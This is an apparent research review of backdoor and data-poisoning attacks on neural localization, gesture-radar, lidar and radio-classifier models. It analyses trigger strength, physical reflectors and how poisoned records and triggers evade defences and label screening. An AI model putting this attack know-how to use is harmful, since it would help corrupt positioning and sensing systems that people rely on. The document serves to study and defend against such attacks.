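An error of 20 metres in a room 11 metres long sounds like a devastating attack. Most of it, however, comes from where the attacker put the false label. This can be checked by calculation, assuming that the test positions are spread evenly over the surveyed area and that the RMSE averages over the two coordinates. If one coordinate is spread over a width w around a centre m, and the model always outputs t, the average squared error in that coordinate is

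(m − t)² + w²/12

Indoors, with every output at (0, 0), this gives 26.94² + 1.2²/12 = 725.9 for the first coordinate and 8.925² + 5.49²/12 = 82.2 for the second. The square root of their average is 20.1 metres. Outdoors, with every output at (200, 200), the same calculation gives 159 metres. Noise triggers that worked had reported errors of 19.1 to 20.0 metres indoors and 163 to 169 metres outdoors.

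The close match in two scenes of such different size is good evidence that the networks mapped triggered measurements to the attacker's position. The match also shows which version of RMSE the study used, since straight-line errors would have been about 28 and 225 metres.

The size of the error is therefore almost useless as a measure of how well the attack worked. A perfect attack would have produced an error of 1,018 metres if the indoor label had been (−1000, −1000), 2.3 metres if it had been at the corner of the strip nearest the origin, and 1.15 metres if it had been at the strip's centre. The last figure is hardly more than the 0.95 metres of the model with no backdoor. The attack error would have distinguished these cases, but Zhao and colleagues do not report it, and it can only be roughly inferred. Outputs that fell about 5% short of the target, or 1.4 metres, would explain the lowest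 of the indoor figures.

Both targets lie outside the surveyed area, and the indoor one is 28 metres from the middle of the strip, so anyone who checks the poisoned labels against a floor plan can easily notice them. The distance may also have made the backdoor easier to learn, because squared error gives distant labels more weight. Before the network learns the trigger, each indoor poisoned record contributes about 808 to the loss. At a poisoning rate of 0.01, this adds 8.1 for every clean record, while a clean record itself contributes 1.8 at the baseline accuracy. The poisoned one per cent of the data therefore dominates training until the network learns the trigger.

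For a target at the centre of the strip, the 8.1 falls to 0.03. A network with unlimited data and training time would learn either target, but one trained for only ten epochs might not learn the nearer one. An attacker who wants a device to appear one aisle away from its true position needs a nearby target, and the study did not test any.

### Did the models still work without the trigger?

The indoor baseline is too inaccurate to support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that poisoning generally leaves accuracy on clean data intact. A program that ignored the radio signal and always reported the centre of the strip would have an RMSE of about 1.15 metres. The unpoisoned network's RMSE was about 0.95 metres, which means its mean squared error was less than a third lower.

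Insufficient training is the most likely reason for Zhao and colleagues' error of nearly a metre. Boora and colleagues show an indoor example with an error of 0.07 metres, from a network with the same sequence of filter sizes. One example does not establish that network's average accuracy, but it suggests that errors far below a metre are possible in the scene. Zhao and colleagues do not say how they divided the records between training and testing. If they did so at random, most test positions had a training position about a centimetre away, which makes their error even more surprising.

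Two of the poisoned indoor models were more accurate than the unpoisoned one, with clean errors of 0.41 and 0.83 metres. There is no reason for poisoned records to improve a localization model, so the difference probably comes from the random starting weights used in training. The study reports no repeated runs, so the size of this variation is unknown. If it can reach half a metre, a backdoor that added 10 or 20 centimetres to the error would go unnoticed.

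The other two indoor models failed on clean data, with errors of 6.98 and 19.67 metres. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the trigger was too faint for the network to recognise, so it could not determine which position to report. The squared-error formula gives a much smaller effect. At this poisoning rate, the shared output moves only 1/101 of the way to the target, which would raise the clean error from 0.95 to about 0.97 metres.

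A failed training run would explain the 19.67 better. If a network's outputs stay close to zero, every predicted position is near (0, 0) and both errors are about 20 metres. Because (0, 0) is also the attacker's target, a broken model looks the same as a successful attack in the triggered column. The 6.98 is harder to interpret, though a network that wrongly sent 12% of clean measurements to the target would produce it. Repeating the runs with a different indoor target would show which explanation is right.

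The outdoor models are a better test, because they all beat the 45-metre error that always guessing the centre would give. Zhao and colleagues describe the clean errors of 17.55 and 20.18 metres as increases of about 10 metres, which implies a baseline of roughly 8 to 10 metres. Two of the three working noise triggers therefore about doubled the clean error. The third left it at 6.16 metres, below the implied baseline. With the faintest trigger, the model was more accurate on triggered measurements (15.21 metres) than on clean ones (23.07 metres), which again looks like unexplained variation.

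Only three of the eight noise settings, the first two indoors and the third outdoors, redirected triggered measurements without affecting clean ones. The direct millimetre-wave evidence for the noise trigger is therefore limited to two trained models, each compared with a baseline that was little better than guessing.

### Why faint noise works

In the first two indoor settings, the noise adds about 0.0001 to a typical cell, less than 1% of the largest natural value. But it adds this to all 1,024 cells. With mean and standard deviation both at 0.0001, the trigger's total size is

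√(1,024 × (0.0001² + 0.0001²)) ≈ 0.0045

which is close to the one-cell trigger of 0.005 that Zhao and colleagues recommend indoors. The network can collect this scattered change easily. Each filter in its first layer covers 16 by 16 cells, a quarter of the ADP. A filter that simply added up its 256 cells would see a rise of about 0.026, more than the largest single value that occurs naturally.

Total size also predicts fairly well which triggers redirect the output. Outdoors, at a poisoning rate of 0.01, one-cell triggers worked at 0.005 and failed at 0.001, while noise triggers worked at 0.0064 and 0.0091 and failed at 0.00091. Indoors, the only noise trigger that clearly failed to produce a usable backdoor had a size of 0.00045, between the one-cell size that failed and the one-cell sizes that worked. However, two indoor triggers of the same size, 0.0032, left clean errors of 0.83 and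 6.98 metres, so size does not explain everything.

Zhao and colleagues explain the failures differently. They observe that clean error rose each time they reduced the standard deviation, and suggest that a more even pattern is harder to recognise. However, reducing the standard deviation also makes the trigger smaller. At a mean of 0.00001, cutting the deviation from 0.0001 to 0.00001 shrinks the whole pattern sevenfold. Their experiments don't separate the effect of evenness from that of size, and each comparison is based on single runs.

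The noise trigger is called invisible because a person looking at the ADP as a picture would not spot it. The idea comes from image research, where people inspect the images. Few operators are likely to look at thousands of ADPs one by one, and a program that summed the cells could detect the change as easily as the network does.

### What the simulation leaves out

Zhao and colleagues add both triggers to the finished ADP, after all the signal processing. Fourier matrices are invertible, so every altered ADP corresponds to some channel matrix, but a transmitter might not be able to create that matrix. The paper names more realistic triggers as future work. As it stands, the attack suits someone who can edit data files or controls the software between the antennas and the model.

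The study also sets out an optimisation that it does not carry out. The stated aim is to find the trigger t that moves the output furthest, subject to a size limit ε:

t* = argmax d(F_θ(x + t), F_θ(x)), with |t| ≤ ε

Here d is the straight-line distance between two outputs. Solving this properly would take a lot of computation, because the weights θ depend on the trigger and each candidate trigger would need a newly trained network. Zhao and colleagues instead chose the shapes by hand and tried a few strengths. A more determined attacker might find triggers that need less strength or fewer records, so the failures in the table do not establish the limits of the attack. The formula also depends only on how far the output moves, so it describes an untargeted attack, whereas the poisoned labels describe one that targets a fixed position.

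Ray tracing computes one channel for each position, and the study mentions no added receiver noise. Real noise could hide the faintest triggers or set one off by accident. Receiver noise is always positive after the absolute-value step, so a noisier receiver raises all the quiet cells of an ADP together, much as the trigger with a mean of 0.0001 and a deviation of 0.00001 does. A model with that backdoor might place an honest device at the target position whenever interference was heavy. Operators might then discover the attack, or mistake the error for an ordinary fault. The simulation can't show whether this would happen.

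Zhao and colleagues tested no defence, but they remark that a defender could probably detect and remove the one-cell trigger because it always appears in the same place with the same value.

### Does a different kind of network resist?

A neural ordinary differential equation (ODE) model replaces some of a network's separate layers with a continuous process. Its internal state h starts from the input x and changes according to a learned function f_w:

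dh/dt = f_w(h(t), t), with h(0) = x

A numerical solver integrates the equation up to a time T, and the rest of the network computes the position from h(T). Boora and colleagues tested this design in the two DeepMIMO scenes against adversarial examples, not backdoors. Indoors, the convolutional network had an RMSE of 22.45 metres and the neural ODE 8.47 metres under projected gradient descent, an attack that alters the input in repeated small steps. Including adversarial examples with their correct positions in the training data reduced these errors to 3.80 and 1.06 metres.

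The last figure is less impressive than it appears. If these models covered the same indoor strip, always guessing its centre would give an error of 0.9 to 1.2 metres, depending on whether the RMSE averages over two coordinates or three. Such a guess is useless for localization, yet no attack on the input can change it. The outdoor results are more convincing. With adversarial training, the neural ODE had an error of 15.38 metres under attack and the convolutional network 20.14 metres, both far below the 37 to 45 metres of a constant guess.

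Some evidence suggests that the advantage extends to poisoned training data. In a comparison on the same two scenes, the neural ODE was again less affected than the convolutional network when the data was poisoned by adding false records, altering existing ones or both. However, localization error grew with the number of poisoned records, as in ordinary data poisoning, so the result does not show that a neural ODE would fail to learn a trigger. A model that responds less to small changes might just need a larger trigger.

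### Later work on radio models

Research since 2023 has mostly moved to related tasks, and no published study seems to have repeated the localization experiment with better-trained models or nearer targets. The most similar task is beam selection, in which a base station uses a device's location to choose the direction for its millimetre-wave signal. *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) cites earlier work in which attackers place objects in the surroundings to make a backdoored system choose a poor beam. Because beam selection uses location as an input rather than predicting it, for localization this result suggests only that a change in the surroundings can serve as a trigger.

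The 2025 paper's own attack uses the wireless channel, rather than a pattern added to the image, as the trigger for a model that reconstructs transmitted images. A localization model takes the channel as its input, so the equivalent poisoned record would be a genuine measurement made under an unusual propagation condition and paired with a false label. Nobody appears to have tried this on a positioning model.

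Other attacks on positioning and beam selection do not alter the training data. *Security Risks in Vision-Based Beam Prediction* (2025) presents an attack on models that choose millimetre-wave beams from camera images. Ezemaduka and Abouzeid (2025), in *A Beamforming Attack on Deep Learning-Based Spectrum Violator Localization*, study transmitters that aim their beams so that uncompromised sensors record genuine but misleading signal strengths. *Sec5GLoc* (2025) proposes a more secure design for 5G indoor localization and describes carefully timed extra reflections as another way to mislead a model. A backdoor attacker could use the last two methods to deliver a trigger.

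Several studies plant backdoors in other radio models. Salmi and Bogucka have published two on modulation classification, the task of recognising how a transmitter has encoded its signal. In *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026), they note that most threats studied so far come from other fields, such as computer vision. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (2026), they make the trigger from a radio amplifier's distortion, so it arises in the transmitter and nobody has to edit the recorded data.

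*Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (2026) reports the same trade-off between trigger strength and poisoning rate that Zhao and colleagues found. Semantic communication sends a learned summary of a message's meaning instead of its exact bits. Two transmitters share a receiver, and the attacker adds a trigger waveform to their combined signal before a neural network decodes it. The attack success rate stayed high over a broad range of settings and fell when the trigger was weaker or poisoning less frequent. The trigger enters one step earlier than in Zhao and colleagues' attack, in the received signal. The attacker also needs more power, because the poisoning takes place inside the training loop.

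A reported position can also be the trigger. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), vehicles train a model to recognise threats from the messages they receive, and the attacker mislabels messages whose reported position is near a chosen point such as (0, 0). The models were more resistant when vehicles trained together than when each trained alone. The paper offers little evidence about how to corrupt a localization model, but it suggests how someone might use a corrupted one. An attacker who can make a device appear at a fixed point could use that point to activate a backdoor in a second system.

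*Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025), which has the same first author as the earlier localization study, describes an attack that plants a backdoor in a pretrained model. Here "fingerprinting" means recognising individual devices by small imperfections in their transmitters, not locating them. The attacker needs neither the victim's data nor any labels. Using substitute recordings, the attacker retrains the model so that its internal summary of a clean signal stays about the same, while each trigger produces a summary fixed in advance. Any classifier later built on this model inherits the backdoor.

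The same method should work on a pretrained localization model. Every triggered measurement would produce the same internal summary and therefore the same coordinates, so devices in different places would all appear at one point. The difference is that the attacker could not choose this point in advance, because the operator's own training on local data would determine it.

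## Experiments with physical triggers

In the localization simulations, the trigger was a set of numbers added to a finished ADP. An attacker in a real building would have to produce the same change with a transmitter or a reflecting object, and the change would have to survive the radio channel and the receiver. The most relevant experiment used a millimetre-wave radar that recognises hand gestures. Experiments on lidar detectors and radio classifiers provide further evidence, but none of these experiments tested a model that locates a device or a person by millimetre wave.

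### How a transmitted trigger combines with the channel

A trigger sent by radio reaches the antennas together with the device's own signal. The two combine as complex numbers before the receiver takes the absolute value. If H_t is the trigger's contribution to the channel matrix, the ADP becomes

A = |V (H + H_t) F|

Suppose that in one cell the device's signal has magnitude a, the trigger has magnitude b, and their phases differ by φ. The cell then contains

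√(a² + b² + 2ab × cos φ)

The cell's value equals a + b, as in the simulations, only when the phases match. When the phases are opposite, the cell contains the difference between a and b, so the trigger can lower a value it was supposed to raise.

A transmitted trigger adds to the natural signal or subtracts from it, depending on their relative phase. At 60 GHz the wavelength is 5 millimetres, so lengthening one path by 2.5 millimetres turns addition into subtraction, and few attackers could position their equipment that precisely relative to a moving device. If a trigger of 0.0005 falls in a cell whose natural value is 0.01, the result can be anything from 0.0095 to 0.0105, and the average increase over all phases is only about 0.000006, an eightieth of the trigger's size. If the natural value is 0.0001, the result stays between 0.0004 and 0.0006 whatever the phase. A transmitted trigger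 is therefore most consistent at angles and delays where little else arrives.

The noise pattern that covers the whole ADP would lose more of its strength when transmitted. The most even version that still worked added about 0.0001 to every cell, which is also the smallest natural value indoors. With random phases, a trigger of that size raises the quietest cells by 27% of its own strength on average, and stronger cells by less. The output of a first-layer filter that sums 256 cells rose by about 0.026 in the simulation but would rise by at most 0.007 with the transmitted pattern.

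Geometry also makes a physical trigger less consistent. Its angle and delay depend on where the attacker's transmitter or reflector stands, and a path that falls between two cells of the angle-delay grid spreads over several of them. An attacker could create the poisoned records with the real trigger so that the network learns these variations, but the network needs more examples to learn a less consistent trigger.

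### Metal reflectors in front of a radar

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues used pieces of aluminium as triggers. Their network classifies a hand gesture from 32 successive range-angle heatmaps, called frames. Three people performed six gestures (push, pull, left and right swipes, and clockwise and anticlockwise turns) in front of a 76–81 GHz radar. They stood at 12 positions between 0.8 and 2 metres away and repeated each gesture 40 times at each position, which gave 8,640 samples. Before the attack, the network classified 99.42% of the test samples correctly.

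The attacker in this study contributes training data and knows the network's design, but has no access to the operator's computers. The trigger is a flat aluminium square, 5 or 10 centimetres wide, taped to the attacker's body. It needs no power and no synchronisation with the radar. Bi and colleagues performed each gesture under attack nine times at each position, using eight recordings for testing and one for poisoning. To make a poisoned record, they replaced some frames of a clean recording with frames that showed the reflector, and changed the label. They tested the attack on unspliced recordings of the physical trigger.

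The table gives the results for the larger reflector, with 8 of the 32 frames replaced and an injection rate of 0.4. The values are averages over 30 training runs and are approximate because they were read from graphs.

| Gesture and attacker's label | Attack success rate | Any wrong label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, labelled pull | Above 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Left swipe, labelled right swipe | Above 80% | 90% | 90% |
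| Push, labelled right swipe | Above 60% | 85% | Above 90% |
| Push, labelled anticlockwise turn | Above 70% | 90% | Above 90% |

The gestures in each of the first two pairs are mirror images, and the backdoor worked better for them than for gestures with different paths. The second and third columns differ in the same way as attack error and triggered error do for a position model. When the attacker wanted a push to register as a right swipe, the network labelled up to a quarter of the triggered pushes as neither a push nor a right swipe. Bi and colleagues do not report how often an unpoisoned network misclassifies the same recordings, so the reflector or the new surroundings may account for some of these errors.

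The attack is described as stealthy because accuracy on clean data remains high. That accuracy still falls from 99.42% to between 90% and 95%, which means roughly nine to seventeen times as many mistakes. An operator with a clean model to compare against would notice the drop, but one who had only trained on the poisoned data might take 90% for the system's normal accuracy.

### How robust the reflector was

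The attack's success depended strongly on where the attacker wore the reflector and which frames contained it. Bi and colleagues developed a method for choosing the position and frames that change the features the network relies on as much as possible while changing the heatmap as little as possible. With this method, the attack succeeded 84% of the time. The rate fell to 66% with the reflector in a poorer place, such as on the leg, and to 57% when the attacker poisoned the first eight frames instead of the chosen ones. With neither choice made by the method, the attack still succeeded 48% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from random guessing among six gestures.

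Hiding the aluminium under clothing made little difference, and the success rate was still 82%. Its size also mattered little, although the larger square has four times the area. The smaller one may already have been conspicuous enough for the network to detect. Another possible reason is that a flat plate reflects radar like a mirror, so a larger plate returns a stronger echo but over a narrower range of directions.

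The backdoor also worked at angles and distances missing from the training data. At 1.6 metres from the radar, every attack succeeded at all seven angles tested between −30 and 30 degrees. A few attacks failed when the distance changed, which Bi and colleagues attribute to the changing strength of the echo. In their signal model, echo amplitude falls with the square of the distance, so a reflector's echo at 2 metres has about a sixth of its amplitude at 0.8 metres. They used their best-trained model for these tests, and attacks on an average one would probably fail more often.

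The test in a different room is limited evidence that the attack works in new surroundings. Bi and colleagues collected the clean training data in a dormitory hallway and carried out the attacks in a classroom but, by their description, took the frames for the poisoned records from the same set of recordings as the attacks. If so, the network saw the classroom mainly in records with false labels, and could have learned to associate something about the room, or about the person performing the gesture, with the attacker's label. The signal processing removes stationary clutter, which should weaken this effect. Testing the network on gestures recorded in the classroom without a reflector would show how much of the effect remained, but Bi and colleagues do not report which room their clean test samples came from.

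### From gestures to positions

For localization, the most useful finding is that a cheap passive object can activate a backdoor at millimetre-wave frequencies, even though small movements change the phase of its echo. Bi and colleagues model the radar signal as a sum of echoes from small patches of the body and the reflector, each with a phase that depends on its path length. At these frequencies, moving the reflector by 1 millimetre changes the round trip by half a wavelength. Its echo must therefore have reinforced the body's in some frames and opposed it in others, yet the trigger still worked. The 32 frames of input probably helped, and a localization model that estimates a position from a single heatmap would not have this advantage.

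Classifiers and position models also differ in their output. An attack on a classifier counts as a complete success if the attacker's class gets the highest probability, even if that is only 60%. A position model trained on squared error that gave the target the same weight would report a point 60% of the way from the true position to the target. In the 10-metre corridor used earlier, a device at 2 metres with a target of 9 metres would appear at 6.2 metres, an attack error of 2.8 metres. Attack success rates from classification can therefore hide an incomplete backdoor that would be obvious in coordinates.

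A gesture network also learns to ignore where a person stands, because a push is the same gesture at any distance. A localization model has to estimate that position, so a backdoor that produces a fixed false position would have to make the model override the information it normally reports. The radar experiment did not test whether a backdoor can do this.

The result is still harder to apply to channel fingerprints. A metal plate near a phone adds a reflected path whose angle and delay depend on where both objects are relative to the base station. The same plate would therefore leave a different pattern in the ADP at each position, whereas the simulations used fixed patterns.

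The amount of poisoning also limits the comparison. Bi and colleagues do not define their injection rate, and the lowest they tested was 0.1. If a rate of 0.4 means 40% of the training samples for the gesture under attack, about 460 of the 6,912 training samples were poisoned. That is a poisoning rate of about 0.07, seven times the 0.01 used in most of the localization simulations. If 0.4 means 40% of the entire training set, the rate is 40 times as high as in those simulations. The training data also came from only three people, so it is unclear how the backdoor would perform on a system trained on a large and varied population.

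### Lidar detectors and a painted plate

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. A detector trained on such clouds draws a box around each object and reports its class, position and size. The position and size are continuous outputs, as in localization.

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) trained detectors with a simulated trigger and tested them with a real one. They added the simulated trigger to cars in 15% of the training data, which came from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and changed the labels so that these cars had much smaller boxes or none. For the test, they attached a 20 by 30 centimetre metal plate to the rear window of a car. The plate was coated with titanium dioxide paint and looked like a "Baby on Board" sign. They recorded about 500 samples with lidar and camera at various distances and angles.

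When the aim was to shrink the box, the attack succeeded in 90% to 94% of cases against three lidar detectors and 95.91% against a detector that also used the camera. Two earlier attacks, adapted to use the same sign, succeeded in only 34% to 50% of cases against the lidar detectors. Several of the published rates correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 49 (93.87% is 46 and 95.91% is 47), so each rate probably comes from about 50 test cases, and differences of a few percentage points mean little.

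The study gives useful evidence about how triggers simulated in data files differ from physical objects. A real plate returns fewer laser points when it is further away. At medium distances, the attack succeeded 80% of the time when the simulated trigger copied this effect and 30% when it did not. Copying the brightness of the paint mattered less than Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest. On the detector with a camera, the attack succeeded 95.91% of the time with carefully modelled brightness and 91.83% with random values, probably a difference of two cases.

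How well a material worked depended heavily on the sensor. On the same detector, plain aluminium succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for paper imitations of the sign. Smooth metal reflects a laser beam like a mirror, usually away from the sensor, while the paint scatters it in many directions. Aluminium nevertheless worked well as a radar trigger. A lidar result can therefore support the general idea of a physical trigger, but it is weak evidence of which objects would work against a millimetre-wave system.

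These experiments show that a real object can control a continuous output, in this case the size of the box, but the attack did not try to move the box to a false position. It also needed a fair amount of poisoned data. On one of the lidar detectors, success fell from 94% to 70% when the poisoned share dropped from 15% to 5%.

### A simulated lidar trigger with correct labels

Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, used far less poisoned data, but their trigger exists only in simulation. They inserted a cluster of points into 16 of 3,260 training scenes (0.5%), always on a car and without changing any labels. They then placed the same cluster on pedestrians and cyclists to make the detector report cars. This worked in 73% of cases on average, compared with 42% for a random cluster of the same size used in the same training procedure.

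Both clusters made the detector miss nearly every pedestrian and cyclist. Optimising the trigger mostly changed what the detector reported in their place, so that it more often reported a car and less often reported nothing. A dense cluster of 1,000 points might hide a person even from an unpoisoned detector, so the false cars are better evidence of a backdoor than the missing people.

An attacker might also struggle to build this trigger. It began as a ball of points with a radius of 1 metre, and success was low for radii of 0.9 metres or less. The physical version could be about as large as the pedestrian carrying it. Parsons and Li present the study as a demonstration of feasibility and leave building a real trigger to future work.

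The success rate also depended on how close to the trigger a false car had to appear. The limit was 3 metres for the main detector. For a second detector, Parsons and Li widened it to 5 metres and raised the poisoning rate to 10%, but the optimised trigger still succeeded less often than the random one (47.5% against 56.5%). When they counted only confident detections, the optimised trigger succeeded more often (25.5% against 8%).

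Another trigger, a box with the proportions of a car, worked less well, and the false cars appeared at a median distance of 7.7 metres from it. An attacker targeting localization might want such a position error, but here it was a side effect, and nobody had chosen its direction or distance.

The effect of the poison on clean performance is uncertain. The poisoned detector's average precision, a standard score that combines missed and false detections, was 6.1 points below the original's. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to retraining rather than the poison, because the version with the random trigger lost 7.7 points. But that version was also trained on poisoned scenes, so the proper comparison would be a detector retrained on clean data alone.

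### Radio classifiers

The highest success rates come from attacks on classifiers that identify a radio signal's modulation or the device that sent it. In *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues used two sets of real recordings made below the millimetre-wave band, one covering 24 types of modulation and the other 16 Wi-Fi transmitters. Their attacker runs the training service and adjusts the trigger and the network together, so that the trigger works and resembles the ordinary signal. They poisoned up to 10% of the records and altered up to 10% of the samples in each. The attack succeeded in more than 99.2% of cases and reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points.

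The signals in this study are real, but the trigger is digital. During the attack, malicious software on the receiver adds the trigger to a signal that has already arrived, so it never has to combine with anything in the air. The equivalent in localization is an intruder who can edit the channel measurement before the model receives it. For such an intruder, the 99.2% is evidence that a trained trigger can be both faint and reliable, but it is weak evidence of what an attacker with only a transmitter could do.

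Tang and colleagues also report success rates above 99.5% without changing any labels. In this version, however, the training procedure rewards the network for moving its output away from the correct label whenever the trigger is present, so an attacker who only contributed data could not carry it out.

The amplifier attack by Salmi and Bogucka comes closer to a transmitted trigger, but it was tested only in simulation, despite the word "physical" in the paper's title. Distortion from a simulated amplifier passes through a fading channel with added noise before it enters the training data. With 5% of the signals poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels, and its success rate stayed above 92% from −8 to 10 decibels. Two earlier attacks needed 12% and 15% poisoning to reach the same 95% rate.

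The test of the finished backdoor leaves out much of the physical problem. The attacker is supposed to transmit the trigger at the same time as someone else's signal, but the published equation adds the two directly, without passing the trigger through a channel of its own. Salmi and Bogucka cite earlier work for the claim that fading does not affect triggers. A localization model would be a much harder case, because the channel itself is the measurement and the trigger's phase relative to it changes the result.

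Salmi and Bogucka also simulated their other attack, which places a short pattern in the part of the signal to which the classifier is most sensitive. Against a convolutional network, its success rate was 69% at a signal-to-noise ratio of −16 decibels and 80% at 16 decibels. The study's 4% "poisoning ratio" is the share of samples altered within a signal, so it cannot be compared with the poisoning rates used elsewhere.

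### Reported results against defences

Three defences appear repeatedly in the radio studies. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for the smallest change that sends inputs to each class, and flags a class that needs an unusually small one. STRIP disturbs an input in several ways and flags it if the predicted class never changes. Activation clustering sorts the network's internal responses into groups, because triggered inputs may form their own group.

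Tang and colleagues report that their trigger evaded Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Salmi and Bogucka give figures for the amplifier attack against both of these defences and a third, based on clustering. Neural Cleanse flags a class when its anomaly index exceeds 2, but the indices ranged from 0.92 to 1.13. STRIP measures how varied the predictions are, and its average score was 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones, too close to tell them apart. The clustering score was about 0.07, whereas a clear separation would give more than 0.4.

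For their second attack, Salmi and Bogucka report the same range of anomaly indices, difference in STRIP scores (0.02) and detection confidence (54%) as for the first. The two attacks use different triggers and differently sized signals, so identical results to two decimal places would be very unlikely. Until someone repeats the tests, it is safer to count them as one result.

The same paper shows that these defences can work on radio signals. Against an earlier attack by other researchers, Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.6, STRIP separated triggered signals from clean ones with 95% confidence, and activation clustering detected 72% of the triggered signals. Whether an attack evades these defences therefore depends on its trigger. These figures do not apply directly to localization, because Neural Cleanse and STRIP both rely on a list of classes, and a model that outputs coordinates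 has no such list.

### Systems in everyday use

All of these experiments took place in laboratories, in simulations or with test equipment that the researchers controlled, so they cannot show whether anyone has planted a backdoor in a working localization system. A lack of public reports would not rule this out, because such an attack would be hard to recognise. The false position would look like the errors that reflections and interference cause every day. To identify the cause, the operator would need the raw measurement from that moment, but many systems may keep only the coordinates. A company that found a backdoor might also prefer not to disclose it.

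The absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that none has occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an attack has occurred somewhere, and that an attack has a 5% chance of becoming public. If no report appears, the chance that one has occurred falls only to about 9.5%. Other percentages would lead to the same conclusion as long as most attacks would go unrecognised. The absence of reports is equally weak evidence that hidden attacks are common, especially as 3GPP has only recently standardised neural positioning and attackers may so far have had few systems worth targeting.

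## Screening the training data

An operator who holds the training records can search them for poisoned samples. The simplest checks need only the records and a map. Others need a log of contributors, an independent way to calculate positions, or a model already trained on the suspect data. No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on poisoned millimetre-wave fingerprints, so the evidence comes from option pricing, images, Wi-Fi and other radio tasks.

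### Checking labels against the map and against neighbours

The simplest check rejects any record whose position label lies outside the surveyed area. It would have removed every poisoned record in the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, because both target positions lie outside that area. An attacker can avoid the check by choosing a false position inside the building.

A second check relies on the fact that measurements made close together usually resemble each other. For each record, the operator finds the most similar measurements, takes the median of their positions and compares it with the record's own label. Suppose that fingerprints in the 10-metre corridor have only three cells:

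| Record | Measurement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 | 2.0 m |
| B | 0.78, 0.12, 0.05 | 2.2 m |
| C | 0.76, 0.13, 0.06 | 2.4 m |
| D (one of several similar records) | 0.20, 0.30, 0.55 | 9.0 m |
| P (poisoned) | 0.79, 0.11, 0.10 | 9.0 m |

The attacker made P from a genuine measurement at 2.1 metres by adding 0.05 to the last cell and changing the label. P is about 0.05 from A, B and C, its three nearest neighbours, and 0.77 from D. The median label of those neighbours is 2.2 metres, which is 6.8 metres from P's own label, so the operator removes P. Record A has B, C and P as neighbours. Their median label is 2.4 metres, close enough to A's own label for the operator to keep A. Using their average label, 4.5 metres, would make A look suspicious even though it is genuine.

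The check fails when poisoned records are each other's nearest neighbours. They all contain the same trigger, which cancels out when the operator compares them, so two poisoned records made at nearby points look as similar as two clean ones. If the attacker had made three such records around the 2-metre mark, each would have the other two among its three nearest neighbours, so the median would be 9 metres and all three would pass. A large trigger makes this more likely because it moves the poisoned records away from the clean ones.

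Nearby targets and repeated geometry also weaken the check. Two identical warehouse aisles can produce almost the same ADP, so a correctly labelled record from one aisle may have neighbours from the other. If the operator tolerates position disagreements of one aisle's width to avoid false alarms, an attacker can shift reported positions by one aisle without setting off the check.

Clean-label poisoning evades label checks because the attacker alters the measurement but leaves its label correct. One version starts with a measurement from the target position and changes it slightly until the network's internal layers respond as they would to a triggered measurement from elsewhere. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence for image classifiers that finds each sample's neighbours by comparing these internal responses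 instead of the raw data. A localization version would compare each measurement's label with its neighbours' positions, but nobody seems to have tried it.

*Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (Singha, Bi and colleagues, 2024) studies false labels in millimetre-wave radar data. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent records with the same label similarly, so a false label pulls unlike records together. Singha and colleagues identify three kinds of label poisoning and propose a selective form of contrastive learning as a defence. The labels are activities rather than positions, and the attacks flip them without planting a trigger.

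*Securing WiFi Fingerprint-based Indoor Localization Systems from Malicious Access Points* (2025) describes a method that detects access points whose signal strengths no longer match the stored fingerprints, with an accuracy above 95% for each type of attack, and replaces their values in the database with estimates. However, the method judges whole transmitters, and an ADP from a single base station has no second transmitter to compare against.

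### Knowing who supplied each record

The neighbour check would work better if the operator logged who contributed each record and compared it only with records from other people. One attacker's records could then no longer be used to confirm each other. Each part of the building would need to be surveyed by at least two contributors, and an attacker with several accounts could still defeat the check.

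Limiting how much each person contributes is less effective. In the indoor simulations, an attacker using the stronger one-cell triggers could still plant a backdoor by poisoning only 0.5% of the training data.

Provenance can also mean proof that nobody has changed a file since its creation. Salmi and Bogucka note that an organisation may restore a clean version of a dataset after suspicious access. This would not undo their amplifier attack, because the original file is already poisoned and its access log contains nothing unusual. A digital signature made inside the sensor would stop the frame splicing that Bi and colleagues used, but it would likewise fail against an attacker who wore the reflector throughout a genuine recording.

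Some earlier defences use provenance to decide which data to test. The operator trains the model with and without the data from one source and keeps that data only if it does not reduce accuracy. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, object that such methods need extensive retraining. They add that these methods cannot find backdoors, because the operator has no triggered data to measure the harm.

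### Comparing the model with a trusted calculation

The earliest detailed study of a backdoor in a regression model, *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (2021), concerns option pricing. An option is a financial contract whose fair price depends on market conditions, and the standard calculation of that price is slow. Li, Kesidis and colleagues trained a network to imitate this calculation from five inputs: a barrier price and a strike price (both relative to the current price), the time to expiry, the volatility and the interest rate. They rescaled each input to between 0 and 1 and used 200,000 correctly priced training records.

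The trigger in this attack is a small region of the input space rather than an added pattern. The barrier and strike must both be between 0.9 and 1, and each of the other three inputs must fall within a given range 0.1 wide. Li and colleagues placed 2,000 records in this region and multiplied their prices by 1.5. Based on the region's volume, only one or two of the randomly scattered clean records would be expected there, so a neighbour check would also have failed because almost nothing in the training data contradicted the false prices.

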